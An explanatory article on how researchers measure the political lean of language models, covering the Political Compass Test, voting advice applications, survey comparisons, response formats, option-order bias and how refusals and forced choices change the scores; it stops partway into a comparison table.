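# How response format changes the measured political alignment of language models

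## What political alignment means and how a score is produced

A large language model is a program that generates text, such as the one that writes ChatGPT's answers. Since early 2023, researchers have put political questions to these models, scored the answers, and reported that a model "leans left" or, more rarely, "leans right". They are measuring political alignment, which is how closely a model's answers match a position on a political scale, the positions of a party, or the opinions of a population. This is separate from "AI alignment", the effort to make AI systems safe.

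The response format is the form in which a model gives its answer. A researcher may require the model to pick an option from a list, let it reason in writing before it picks, or infer a position from text it writes freely. The format is one part of the elicitation protocol, which *Navigating the digital spectrum* (Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) defines as the whole procedure for asking for, obtaining and scoring an answer. A leaning measured in one format may not appear in another, so anyone who reads that a model leans left needs to know which format the researchers used.

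"Political alignment" is shorthand for a number computed from a model's answers. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) use the term "LM opinions" for brevity. They add in a footnote that they do not claim models have opinions of their own, only that models reflect the opinions of the people involved in their design.

### How a model arrives at an answer

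Language models process and generate text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. If the text ends with a question and four lettered options, the researcher can let the model generate a full reply, or can just look at the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the first token.

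Temperature controls how randomly the software picks each token. At zero it always picks the most probable token, and at higher settings it sometimes picks less probable ones. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, used zero to make the replies repeatable, while Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2024), in *GermanPartiesQA*, used 1 because ordinary users probably encounter that setting. When Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rodrigues (2023), in *More human than human*, asked ChatGPT each of their questions 100 times, its answers to some of them ranged from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", so a single run would have given only one random draw from that range.

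After its initial training on large amounts of text, a language model only continues the text it receives. Developers call this a base model. They turn it into an assistant by instruction tuning, which is further training on instructions paired with good answers, and they often add training on human judgements of quality. *The political ideology of conversational AI* (Hartmann, Schwenzow and Witte, 2023) reports that human trainers first wrote example answers for ChatGPT and then ranked alternative answers, and that OpenAI used the rankings to adjust the model. Political preferences could enter through the original text or through the people who wrote and ranked the answers.

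A model's default answer is the one it gives when nobody has assigned it a role. A persona prompt assigns a role, such as "pretend you are a Democrat", or "You are" followed by the name, party and birth year of a member of the German parliament. Batzner and colleagues also ran prompts that began "I am" and the politician's name, in which the user claims to be the politician, to test whether the model adjusts its answers to the user. Default and role answers measure different things. In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) asked a model built by Anthropic whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. By default, it gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 0.8%. When asked how someone from Russia would answer, it gave 73.9%, while about 31% of actual Russian respondents chose that answer.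 The role answer is evidence of how the model portrays Russians, but a poor guide to what Russians think or to the model's default.

### Three quantities under one name

Political alignment most often means a position on an ideological scale, usually measured with the Political Compass Test (PCT), an online questionnaire launched in 2001. Its makers thought a single left–right line suited economics but misdescribed social attitudes, so they added a second axis. They cite France's National Front, which had a far-right reputation although some of its economic policies were to the left of the French Socialists'. The test has 62 statements: 7 on one's country and the world, 14 on the economy, 18 on personal social values, 12 on wider society, 5 on religion and 6 on sex. The respondent answers each with "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" or "strongly agree", with no neutral option. A weighted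 sum of the answers gives two coordinates between -10 and +10, one running from economic left to right and the other from libertarian to authoritarian.

A model "leans left" on this test if its economic coordinate is negative. Debevc and colleagues see no reason to treat zero as the average citizen's position in any country, and they show that random answers also score zero on average. A score near the centre can therefore mean that the model has moderate views or that its answers carry no political signal.

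Other studies build the scale differently. In *Unveiling Biases in AI* (2025), ChatGPT placed itself on a left–right scale and then answered 16 questions on political economy. Compared with people who gave similar answers, it was further left than it had placed itself. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a "net liberal lean", the percentage of responses that most judges call liberal minus the percentage they call conservative. xAI's model Grok scored as moderate on this measure because its conservative responses on security offset its liberal ones on social justice. Any scale that averages over issues can hide offsetting positions like these.

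Political alignment can also mean agreement with parties on a list of issues, measured with a voting advice application. This is a website where voters respond to policy statements and learn which parties gave the same responses. Germany's Wahl-O-Mat, run by the Federal Agency for Civic Education, has 38 statements and the options "agree", "neutral" and "disagree". In the scoring described by Batzner and colleagues, an answer gets 1 point if it matches the party's, 0 if it is the opposite, and 0.5 if only one of the two is neutral. The percentage of agreement is the total as a share of the maximum. The calculation uses no left–right axis, so a result is called "left" only when the best-matching parties are on the left.

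Ceron, Falk and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Prompt Brittleness*, count that as an advantage over the PCT, because the questionnaire's designers don't have to decide which answers are left-wing. They collected 239 such statements from seven European countries and distinguished a political bias, a steady preference on a single policy, from a political worldview, which requires consistency across policies. The larger models they tested agreed most with left-leaning parties, but also favoured law-and-order policies and had no consistent preference on migration. By this standard, a high match with a left-wing party shows bias on a number of issues but does not prove a left-wing worldview.

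Survey-based studies instead measure how closely the distribution of a model's answers matches the distribution of opinion in a population or culture. Santurkar and colleagues took 1,498 questions from Pew Research Center polls of Americans and compared models with the US public and 60 groups within it. Durmus and colleagues made the same kind of comparison across countries, using 2,556 questions from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and the World Values Survey. When asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, the model they tested gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 41.2% of respondents in the United States and 83.1% in Russia chose it. The model favors the same answer as most Americans but still matches Americans badly, because it gives the minority's answer almost no probability.

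By this measure, a model that "leans liberal" can be less similar to liberals than a model that does not. Santurkar and colleagues score similarity from 0 to 1, based on the distance between two sets of answers. Text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model tuned on human feedback, came closest to liberals (0.721) and was less similar to conservatives (0.683), so it "leans liberal". The base model davinci came closest to moderates, yet its similarity to liberals was higher, at 0.774. The tuned model typically put more than 99% of its probability on one option, whereas real liberals disagree with each other. Santurkar and colleagues stress that alignment in this sense always depends on the comparison group, and that no model could match both Democrats and Republicans on abortion.

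### The first findings, in 2023

All these questionnaires were written for people. Researchers began giving them to language models soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. ChatGPT gained more than a million users within days, which raised the worry that a slant in its answers might reach voters. The questionnaires also came with answers from people or parties, which researchers could compare with the models' answers.

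In January 2023, Hartmann and colleagues were among the first to measure a language model's political alignment. They gave ChatGPT 630 prompts drawn from the Wahl-O-Mat, its Dutch counterpart StemWijzer and the Political Compass Test. On the Wahl-O-Mat, ChatGPT's answers agreed most with the German Greens, who had won 14.8% of the vote in 2021. The agreement was 72.4% (27.5 of 38 possible points), compared with 38.2% for the lowest-scoring party, which the paper labels Nationalists. On StemWijzer, its answers also agreed most with the Dutch Greens, and the Political Compass Test placed it on the libertarian left.

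Motoki and colleagues reached a similar conclusion that August by comparing ChatGPT's default PCT answers with those it gave in the role of an average Democrat or an average Republican. The default answers had a correlation of 0.96 with the Democrat answers and -0.12 with the Republican ones. Because ChatGPT produced both sets of answers, the comparison measures closeness to its imitation of Democrats, not to actual Democrats.

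Studies that included models other than ChatGPT found more variety. Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, tested 14 models on the PCT and found them in all four quadrants. Models in the older BERT family were more authoritarian than the GPT models, possibly because their training text included more books and less of the web. Santurkar and colleagues found that base models best matched moderate, lower-income Americans, while OpenAI's feedback-tuned models best matched liberal, well-educated and wealthier ones. The tuning probably contributed to this difference, but a feedback-tuned model from another company, AI21 Labs, stayed close to the base models. Durmus and colleagues found that the default answers of Anthropic's model were most similar to opinion in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American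 countries.

This early picture rested heavily on GPT-3.5, the model family behind the original ChatGPT. Röttger and colleagues searched the literature in February 2024 and found twelve papers that gave the PCT to a language model. All twelve tested some version of GPT-3.5, and seven tested nothing else. One of the twelve, *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024), covers 24 conversational models and 11 political tests, on the reasoning that the validity of any single test is open to dispute. The models of 2023 are now long out of date, but Debevc and colleagues tested eight models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families in 2026 and still found that most leaned libertarian-left on average.

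### One statement in three formats

In the study by Hartmann and colleagues, ChatGPT disagreed with the PCT statement "The rich are too highly taxed", which fits an economically left-wing position. How a researcher uses the statement to produce a score depends on the response format.

In direct classification, the model only picks an option. Röttger and colleagues ask for its opinion on the proposition, then list the four options with numbers. If the model replies "2) Disagree", the researcher looks up that option's score and adds it to the total. Alternatively, the researcher can skip the reply and read the probability the model assigns to each option. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives "strongly disagree" 30%, "disagree" 55%, "agree" 12% and "strongly agree" 3%. If the options are scored from 0 to 3 in that order, taking the most probable one gives 1, while averaging over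 all four by probability gives 0.88. The difference is small here, but it recurs over 62 statements.

The researcher has by then chosen the wording of the question, the order and labels of the options, the temperature, the number of runs, and whether to count a single answer or the whole distribution of answers. Researchers who read probabilities usually make a less visible choice too, which is to keep only the probabilities of the listed options and rescale them to add up to 100%. The rescaled numbers don't show whether the model's most probable first token was the start of "As an AI, I don't have opinions".

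In the chain-of-thought format, the model sees the same statement but reasons in writing before it chooses an option. It might write a few sentences on what high earners pay and what they manage to avoid, and then choose "disagree". Debevc and colleagues use a similar procedure. Their models first write an answer in prose, then the researchers add a cue such as "Final answer key:" and read the option probabilities at that point. The arithmetic from option to coordinate is the same, but the model now computes those probabilities from a text that includes everything it has just written. If the temperature is above zero, a second run can produce different reasoning and a different option. The researcher decides how long the reasoning may be, in what style the model should write it, and how to word the cue.

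In open-ended generation, the model gets no answer options. Röttger and colleagues have it write, for example, a personal blog post giving its opinion on the statement. The result is several paragraphs with no label, so a person or a program has to assign one. Feng and colleagues generated ten responses per statement and labeled them with a stance detector, a smaller program that estimates whether a text agrees with a statement. They discarded responses on which the detector had low confidence. Röttger and colleagues used a judge model, GPT-4, to sort each text into "agree", "disagree" or "neither".

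That sorting requires judgement. A post arguing that salaries are taxed enough but inherited fortunes too little could reasonably be labelled "disagree" or "neither". The label also gives only a direction, while the PCT needs a strength as well, so the researcher must assign the strength by some rule or report the direction alone. No rule can give "neither" a value on the PCT. Röttger and colleagues tried to keep such cases rare by instructing models to take a "clear stance by either agreeing or disagreeing", which makes the free-text format partly a forced choice too.

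## Direct classification: the model picks an option

Direct classification takes little computation. Debevc and colleagues used about 40 GPU-hours (hours of work by one specialised chip) to read option probabilities from eight models in 14 languages. Having the same models write an answer before choosing took about 672 GPU-hours, in English alone. With direct classification, researchers also don't have to interpret written answers. But they can determine which option a model chose in at least five ways, and the same model can end up with different choices on the same question depending on which way they use.

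### Five ways to obtain a choice

A popular method, according to *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025), is to read the first-token probabilities and take the option whose token has the highest one. This works only if every option starts differently. "Strongly agree" and "strongly disagree" share their first word, so the PCT's options need letters or numbers in front of them. Even an option with a distinct name can begin with several different tokens, so for a question on the 2016 US election, Ahnert and colleagues add up the probabilities of tokens such as "Don", "donald" and "Tru", which all stand for Donald Trump. Companies that sell access to models often return probabilities for only the most likely tokens (20 in OpenAI's interface), so an unlikely option may get no probability at all.

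A common remedy is to restrict the calculation to the valid options. A model first computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token it knows. The softmax function then turns logits into probabilities, by raising the constant *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of the results. Debevc and colleagues apply softmax to the four valid options alone:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j \in V} e^{z_j}}$$

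Here $z_i$ is the logit of option $i$, and $V$ is the set of four valid answer tokens. Dividing each option's ordinary probability by the total for all four gives the same result.

The restricted version keeps the ratios between the options' probabilities but discards their total. Suppose a model gives the four options 2%, 4%, 8% and 6%, and spreads the other 80% over openings such as "Sure" or "As an AI". Its restricted probabilities are 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3. A model that gives the options 10%, 20%, 40% and 30% gets the same restricted probabilities, even though it is certain to start with an option and the first model has only a 20% chance of doing so. Researchers could show this difference by reporting the total next to the score.

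In the answer-prefix method, the researcher starts the model's reply with "My answer is" and reads the probabilities of what comes next. This prevents the model from opening with words like "Sure". A model that would otherwise have declined can still do so in principle, but the prefix steers it towards an option, so the method may hide some refusals.

Researchers without access to a model's probabilities can have it write its choice. In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) had five models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2, answer each PCT statement with a single integer from 0 to 3, and cut off every reply after five tokens. Only one of the 3,712 replies was not a valid number. Some other models comply less reliably. In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025)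 gave the test to seven open models in 14 languages with the instruction "Only give one choice". Meta's Llama 3.1 8B gave unusable answers 0.5% of the time in English and 29.3% of the time in Russian, while the Qwen 3 models almost never did. A model's scores in two languages can therefore be based on quite different numbers of usable answers.

A generated label is a single random draw at temperatures above zero, so Levy Yeyati and colleagues ran each questionnaire four times at a temperature of 0.5. GPT-5.2's economic coordinate in English had a standard deviation of about 0.4 points across runs, which is small on a 20-point scale.

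Structured output prevents unusable replies: at each step, the software blocks every token that could not lead to a valid answer. Ahnert and colleagues have the model fill in a short form whose single field accepts only one of the listed options. This guarantees a reply in the right format, but a model that would otherwise have declined also fills in the field, so the method, like the restricted softmax, doesn't reveal when a model would have declined.

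The output format itself may also affect the answer. *LLMs Are Biased Towards Output Formats!* (Long, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested models on eight tasks using 15 output formats. Across one family of formats, ChatGPT's performance had a variance of 235, a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points. With adjusted prompts and extra training on formatted examples, the variance fell to 0.71. The study measured task performance, and none of the tasks was a political questionnaire, so it is a reason to check whether format affects political answers rather than evidence that it does.

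### When the first token and the written answer disagree

Reading a model's answer from its first token makes sense if that token predicts what the model would go on to write. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested this in *My Answer is C*, using 414 opinion questions from the Pew set that Santurkar and colleagues had assembled. They asked each of six open models every question ten times, shuffling the options each time. For every reply, they compared the option with the most probable first token to the option the model chose in its full text. To identify the option chosen in the text, they trained a classifier on replies they had labelled by hand, and it agreed with their labels 99% of the time.

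Llama 2 7B's first token did not match its text response in 66.2% of cases. The mismatch rate fell with model size, to 13.3% for Llama 2 70B, and the Mistral models generally had lower rates than the Llama ones. Some mismatches were refusals. Llama 2 7B refused about half the questions in its text responses, and each refusal counts as a mismatch if the first token pointed to an option. In a considerable share of mismatches, though, the model did answer but chose a different option from the one its first token suggested.

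Stricter instructions reduced the problem for five of the six models, but showing the model an example of the format mostly made it worse. When the example ended with "Answer: C", Llama 2 70B's most probable option token was "C" about 85% of the time, compared with 32% when the instruction was to start with a single letter. Its written answers were spread more evenly. When Wang and colleagues changed the example to end in "A/B/C", the choices shifted towards A and B, so the example affected the answer as well as the format. An example for a factual question can at least show the correct answer, which a political question doesn't have.

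Opinion questions have no correct answer, so it is hard to say whether the first token or the written text is the better record of a model's opinion. Wang and colleagues therefore ran the same comparison on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Llama 2 7B got 41.0% of the questions right in its written answers and 34.9% by first token, so the first token understated the model's ability on that test. On the opinion questions, the written answers also changed less than the first-token answers when the options were reordered, for every model except Mixtral 8x7B.

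*Look at the Text* (2024) tested more extensive changes to the prompts, and again the written answers were more robust than the first-token answers. With one Mistral model, whose first tokens matched its text, both methods were about equally robust. This suggests the first token is a reasonable shortcut for some models, but researchers have to compare it with the text to find out which ones.

Ahnert and colleagues compared more methods on newer models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3 families. Each model answered political survey questions in the role of particular respondents. The prompts listed the options in full or with an index such as A, B, C, and in the original or reverse order. The table shows the agreement between a model's answers across these four versions, measured with Fleiss's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

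| Method | 1–3B models | 7–8B models | 32–70B models |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-token probabilities | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| First token, valid options only | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.53 |
| Answer prefix ("My answer is") | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Structured output | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.74 |

For the largest models, structured output was clearly the steadiest of these methods, and the prefix barely improved on the plain first token. None of the methods gave steady answers with the smallest models. The 0.34 in the first row may overstate that method's steadiness, because Ahnert and colleagues left out results with more than 10% invalid answers, and first-token methods produce more invalid answers. Steadiness is also weak evidence that the answers match those of real people, which the study measured separately. The models were answering in a role, so the figures may not apply exactly to their default answers.

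When a model reasons before replying, its first token is part of the reasoning, so Ahnert and colleagues read the probabilities at the first token after the reasoning ends. They found that methods based on token probabilities were especially likely to give invalid answers with these models.

This evidence favours structured output, or a generated label that the researcher checks, for anyone who needs only a choice from a large model. Probabilities still have an advantage for scoring, because one pass through the model gives the weight of every option without sampling. Debevc and colleagues chose restricted first-token probabilities for their main experiment for that reason.

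### From a choice to a coordinate

The makers of the PCT have not published its weights, so researchers have had to work them out from the website's results. Debevc and colleagues generated 372 complete sets of random answers, submitted each one to the site and recorded the two coordinates it returned. Each coordinate is a weighted sum of the answers, so every submission gives one linear equation per axis, and a regression can recover the weights. They fitted the weights on 322 of the sets and predicted the coordinates of the other 50 with a typical error of about 0.003 points. The method recovers only the distances between an item's options, not an absolute value for each option, but those distances and a common baseline are enough to compute a score.

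In their reconstruction, 18 items count towards the economic axis, 43 towards the social axis, and none towards both. The remaining item, about whether a free market needs restrictions on monopolies, has no effect. Debevc and colleagues confirmed this on the site, which returned the same coordinates whichever of the four answers they gave. Levy Yeyati and colleagues also count 18 and 43, using weights from Motoki and colleagues. They add up the weights of the chosen answers on each axis, then divide the economic total by 8 and add 0.38, and divide the social total by 19.5 and add 2.41. Gurgurov and colleagues use the same divisors and constants but report 17 economic and 45 social items, so small differences between published coordinates could come from the scoring.

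Both axes are 20 points long, but the economic axis has fewer items, so each one counts for more. Changing the answer to one item from one extreme option to the other moves the economic coordinate by 1.11 points on average, or the social coordinate by 0.47. The economic coordinate is therefore noisier. If a model answered at random, its economic coordinate would vary between runs with a standard deviation of about 2.0 points, compared with 1.2 for the social coordinate. A single run could easily place such a model at -2 on the economic axis and make it look mildly left-wing.

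To see how one item enters the score, take the statement "the freer the market, the freer the people", and treat agreement as the right-wing answer. Assume that the item has the average range of 1.11 points and that its options are equally spaced, 0.37 points apart. (The real weights vary from item to item.) Measured from the item's midpoint, "strongly disagree" is then worth -0.555, "disagree" -0.185, "agree" +0.185 and "strongly agree" +0.555. With probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3, the expected contribution is:

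$$0.1(-0.555) + 0.2(-0.185) + 0.4(0.185) + 0.3(0.555) = +0.148$$

A researcher who takes only the most likely option, "agree", gets +0.185 instead, a difference of 0.037 points. Even if the same difference occurred in the same direction on all 18 economic items, the total would be only about 0.7 points.

Sampling one answer per item is noisier. A single draw from these probabilities has a standard deviation of 0.35 points, and the total over 18 items like this one would have a standard deviation of about 1.5 points across runs.

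Taking the likeliest option avoids this noise, but a small change in the probabilities can then cause a large change in the score. Suppose the probabilities are 0.02, 0.49, 0.47 and 0.02. The expected contribution is almost zero, but the likeliest option gives -0.185. If a trivial rewording swaps the two middle probabilities, the item's contribution jumps to +0.185, even though the probabilities have barely changed. Debevc and colleagues observed the same trade-off when they set the temperature to zero. The choices looked more certain, but the coordinates became more sensitive to small changes in the prompt.

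### Option-order bias

These calculations assume that a model picks an option for its content. Models also pick options for their position in the list or their label, which is called option-order bias. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) tests for this bias in base models, from GPT-2 to the first LLaMA. To separate the effect of position from that of the letter, the study randomised each independently and collected 3,000 responses per question from each model. It found that models preferred whichever option was labelled "A". Without randomisation, the larger models often gave all the options almost equal probability whatever the question was, so the letter could easily determine which option was most likely.

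In instruction-tuned models, the bias is often towards the end of the list. Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues (2025) report in *QSTN* that all nine models in their earlier experiments chose an option more often when it came last than when it came first. Llama 3.1 8B chose the same option over 20 times more often when it came last. When they reversed the options, the share of answers that stayed the same was zero for Llama 3.2 1B, 8% for Llama 3.1 8B, 50% for Llama 3.3 70B and 69% for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Size doesn't fully explain the differences, since Mistral 7B, which is much smaller than Llama 3.3 70B, reached 68%.

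These shifts are large enough to change a finding. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), reversing the answer scale moved the average response of Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, by about 0.20 on a 0-to-1 scale. The shift appeared both with a persona prompt and after extra training to imitate particular groups, so it probably came from the underlying model.

On the PCT, a bias toward the first option can look like a political position. Debevc and colleagues calculate that a model always choosing the first option in the standard order would score about (0.0, +4.36). This score would class the model as economically centrist and clearly authoritarian, although its answers have no political content. Agreement is the left-wing answer on half of the 18 economic items and the right-wing answer on the other half, so giving the same answer to every item cancels out on the economic axis. The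 social items split 12 to 31, so 19 items have no counterpart to cancel them. Each can move the score about 0.23 points from its midpoint, for a total of roughly 4.4.

To cancel the bias, Debevc and colleagues use four arrangements of the options, reversing the order of the option texts, the order of the letters, both, or neither. In the table, 1 and 4 stand for the two extreme options.

| Order of option texts | Order of letters | "Always pick the first" selects | "Always pick A" selects |
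|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | A, B, C, D | 1 | 1 |
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | A, B, C, D | 4 | 4 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | D, C, B, A | 1 | 4 |
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | D, C, B, A | 4 | 1 |

Either habit selects each extreme in two of the four arrangements, so two arrangements score +4.36, the other two score equally far on the libertarian side, and the average is zero. The top two rows alone would cancel both habits. The other two distinguish between the habits, because a model that follows position and a model that follows letters pick different options there. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* uses a simpler approach, reversing the scale for half the responses and converting the answers back before averaging.

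Permuting the order of the options does not correct for a model that agrees with every statement. Such a model still gets a social score well away from zero, because the items are unbalanced. Gurgurov and colleagues therefore counted how often their models chose each option. All the models disagreed slightly more often than they agreed, but their answers varied enough to rule out repeating a single answer.

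Option-order bias is a poor explanation for the strongly left-libertarian scores of larger models. A model that always picked the same option would not score far from zero on the economic axis or much beyond 4.4 on the social axis. Levy Yeyati and colleagues placed GPT-5.2 at (-5.71, -6.09) in English. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) presented the options in both agree-first and disagree-first order and placed GPT-4.1 at (-8.38, -8.10). Option-order bias could shift such scores by a point or so, but it could not produce them. Small scores are more suspect because this bias could account for them.

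### What a score near the centre means

Debevc and colleagues examine responses to individual statements to distinguish a moderate model from one whose answers carry no political signal. They measure how often the model's most likely answer is libertarian-left, the lean that earlier studies had reported. A model that ignores the statements scores 0.50 by construction. They also measure how often this answer is one of the two "strongly" options, which a moderate respondent should rarely choose.

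Gemma 3 1B, the smallest model tested, scores 0.50 for direction on both axes, which is chance level. Yet it picks a "strongly" option on 79% of the economic items and 78% of the social ones. It lands near the centre because its strong answers in opposite directions cancel out. The "strongly" options are at the two ends of the list, so a tendency to choose the first or last option would produce this pattern.

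The results with persona prompts support the same conclusion. Gemma 3 1B's direction score stayed at 0.50 whatever political role the researchers assigned it. Gemma 3 12B's economic coordinate moved from -2.73 by default to +6.94 as a supporter of laissez-faire economics and to -7.42 as a Marxist. The 12B model could hardly have shifted like this without using the content of the statements.

Direction scores rise with size in both model families. They reach 0.71 on the economic axis and 0.70 on the social axis for Gemma 3 27B, so even this model gives the right-leaning answer to nearly three in ten economic items. When Debevc and colleagues told it to answer as a centrist, its share of "strongly" answers on economic items fell from 61% to 21%, but its direction score fell only to 0.64. Its answers became milder but most still leaned left, so a low coordinate can also come from a model that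 has a consistent lean and expresses it weakly.

Many published scores come without item-level counts like these, which makes a central position hard to interpret. Levy Yeyati and colleagues placed GPT-3.5 at (-5.65, -3.87) in English and at (-0.87, +0.31) in French. The model may give more moderate answers in French or respond less consistently to the French statements, and the coordinates alone fit both explanations.

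## Forced choices, neutral answers and refusals

The Political Compass Test has no neutral option, so a model that replies "there are good arguments on both sides" gets no score for that statement. If the researcher adds "you have to pick one of the four options" and the model complies, its answer can be scored, but the score then depends on that instruction as well as on the model.

### Kinds of answer

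An answer is valid if the questionnaire can score it. Röttger and colleagues count a PCT answer as valid only if it picks exactly one of the four options. "Neutral" is therefore invalid on the PCT, although the Wahl-O-Mat offers it as an option.

A neutral answer takes a middle position, such as "both policies are equally good". A two-sided answer gives the arguments for each side without taking a position. In a refusal, the model declines to give a view. Models often combine these, for example by saying "I have no personal opinions" and then summarising both sides, and researchers classify such replies differently. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, counts "I think both sides have real merit" as a position, because the model presents it as its own view, but counts a reply that only describes the two sides as a refusal. Röttger and colleagues put two-sided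 replies and refusals in separate categories. Two studies can therefore report very different refusal rates for the same behaviour.

Even explicit "neutral" answers bring a model closer to some parties than others, so they don't put it in the political centre. The Wahl-O-Mat gives half a point when only one of the two answers being compared is neutral. A model that answered "neutral" to all 38 statements would therefore agree 50% with a party that took a side on everything, and about 58% with a party that was neutral on six. Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025) make the same point in *Large Means Left* about their own Wahl-O-Mat results, where neutral answers matched particular parties. One model they tested, Simplescaling S1, gave 21 neutral answers in German and none in English, where it mostly answered "no" instead.

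### What the scoring rules do

Researchers usually drop answers that take no side, code them as the centre of the scale, ask again, or force a choice. Suppose a questionnaire has 20 statements, scored -1 for a left-wing answer and +1 for a right-wing one. Asked once, with no forced choice, model A gives 4 left-wing answers, 1 right-wing answer and 15 neutral ones. The table shows its average score under each method, using invented numbers for its answers when asked again or forced to choose.

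| Rule for the 15 neutral answers | Left | Right | Neutral | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 4 | 1 | – | -0.60 |
| Code them as the centre | 4 | 1 | 15 | -0.15 |
| Ask again, then drop those still neutral | 6 | 3 | – | -0.33 |
| Force a choice | 9 | 11 | – | +0.10 |

Model B, by contrast, takes a side on every statement, 12 times left and 8 times right, so it scores -0.20 under all four rules. If the researcher drops neutral answers, A looks three times as left-wing as B, although B gave three times as many left-wing answers. Coding neutral answers as the centre makes A look less left-wing than B, and forcing A to choose a side moves its score to the right.

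Dropping answers also changes which questions are compared. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) compared models with European survey respondents using only the questions that every model had answered. This removed eight questions, mostly on controversial topics or specific institutions, where political differences would probably be easiest to see. Dropping whole models raises a similar problem. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) had to exclude Claude 3 Haiku from its analysis of Kamala Harris's popularity but not Donald Trump's, because the model refused only the question about Harris.

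A less obvious problem with asking again is that it can hide how often a model refuses. A model that declines nine times out of ten has an 88% chance of answering at least once in 20 attempts. If the researcher records only that answer, the model's record is the same as that of a model that answers every time.

The rule for counting refusals can change the results a great deal. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, asked models to vote on 48 Swiss referenda in the country's four national languages. Mistral Large voted yes on 17% of them in German and 82% in Romansh. But it refused 42% of the Romansh questions, so the 82% is based on about 28 votes. Counting those refusals as "no" would reduce it to about 48% and narrow the gap between the two languages from 65 points to about 31.

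### Forcing the Political Compass Test

Röttger and colleagues reviewed twelve early studies that used the PCT and found that ten used prompts meant to make the model pick exactly one option. The other two, one of them by Feng and colleagues, let models answer more freely. Some researchers treated forcing a choice as a technical necessity, while one group described it as giving the model "the freedom to manifest its inherent biases". Many of the researchers did not publish their exact prompts, and eight of the twelve studies did not report settings such as temperature.

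The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?*, had already shown how much the response format affects whether ChatGPT gives a direct answer. They were responding to the study by Motoki and colleagues, in which the model never declined to answer. When they put the 62 statements to ChatGPT directly, the GPT-4 version refused 52 and answered 5 directly, while the GPT-3.5 version refused 33 and answered 24 directly. Refusals included replies that gave only someone else's view, such as that of economists. When they required a multiple-choice answer, both versions answered directly about 80% of the time.

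Motoki and colleagues used a stricter prompt, which asked for a list with entries separated by vertical bars. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the model always answered because people who request such a format usually want to feed the output into another program, and OpenAI had probably trained its models to comply. They add that Motoki and colleagues tested text-davinci-003, an older model that ChatGPT did not use. They also report Colin Fraser's finding that reversing the order of "Democrat" and "Republican" in the prompt made the model's own answers agree mostly with Republicans. If that finding holds, the high correlation with Democrats is weak evidence of a left-wing lean.

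Röttger and colleagues then tested forcing systematically in January 2024. They gave all 62 statements to ten models: three sizes of Llama 2, two versions of Mistral 7B, the related model Zephyr, and two versions each of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The unforced prompt ended with the list of options, and four others added increasing pressure:

1. Only answer with the label.
2. You have to pick one of the four options.
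3. The same, "or I will lose my job".
4. The same, with the added threat that the user's grandmother will die.

When not forced to choose, Zephyr and three of the four GPT models gave no valid answers, and the remaining GPT model gave one. Llama 2's share of valid answers ranged from 6.5% for the 7B model to 45.2% for the 13B model. The older Mistral 7B had the highest share, 75.8%, which still left about a quarter of the statements without a score.

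Two of the researchers read 100 of the invalid answers, sampled evenly across the ten models. Of these, 95% emphasized that the model could not hold or express an opinion. Yet only 6% were refusals in the narrow sense, while 63% argued for both sides and 22% argued for one side. The one-sided replies matter for scoring because they have a political direction even though they are invalid. The categories were also hard to apply. The two readers disagreed on 18 of the 100 replies, and in 10 of those cases only one of them had classified the reply as a refusal.

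The forcing prompts affected the models very differently. Mistral's older version gave 100% valid answers under all four prompts, and the GPT-3.5 models gave at least 80.6%. The Llama 2 models complied with the plain instructions but stopped answering when the prompt mentioned a lost job or a dying grandmother. Both GPT-4 models gave few or no valid answers under any prompt. Narayanan and Kapoor had obtained 80% valid answers from GPT-4 a few months earlier, so refusal rates probably depend on the version and the prompt wording as much as on the model.

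### How often current models decline

In 2026, models still often refuse to give their own view when a user asks for it. Timoneda ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six systems. In most of the conversations, the user first revealed a political identity. In the abortion conversations, the user asked "So should abortion be legal?" and then pressed twice for a direct answer. GPT-5.5 declined to give a view in 7% of its answers, while the other five declined in 76% to 100%. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused to answer 83.6% of the questions when Barmettler gave it Smartvote, a Swiss voting advice questionnaire.

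Political writing tasks produce far fewer refusals. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) asked models for help with texts on Swedish election issues, and 0.9% of the 146,350 outputs were refusals. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) measured how often models refused to help with one-sided political requests, and *Poli-Bias* (2026) measured how often they refused prompts about international conflicts. Timoneda also tested four of the models in these two studies.

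| Model | Declined to give a view on abortion | Refused a political task |
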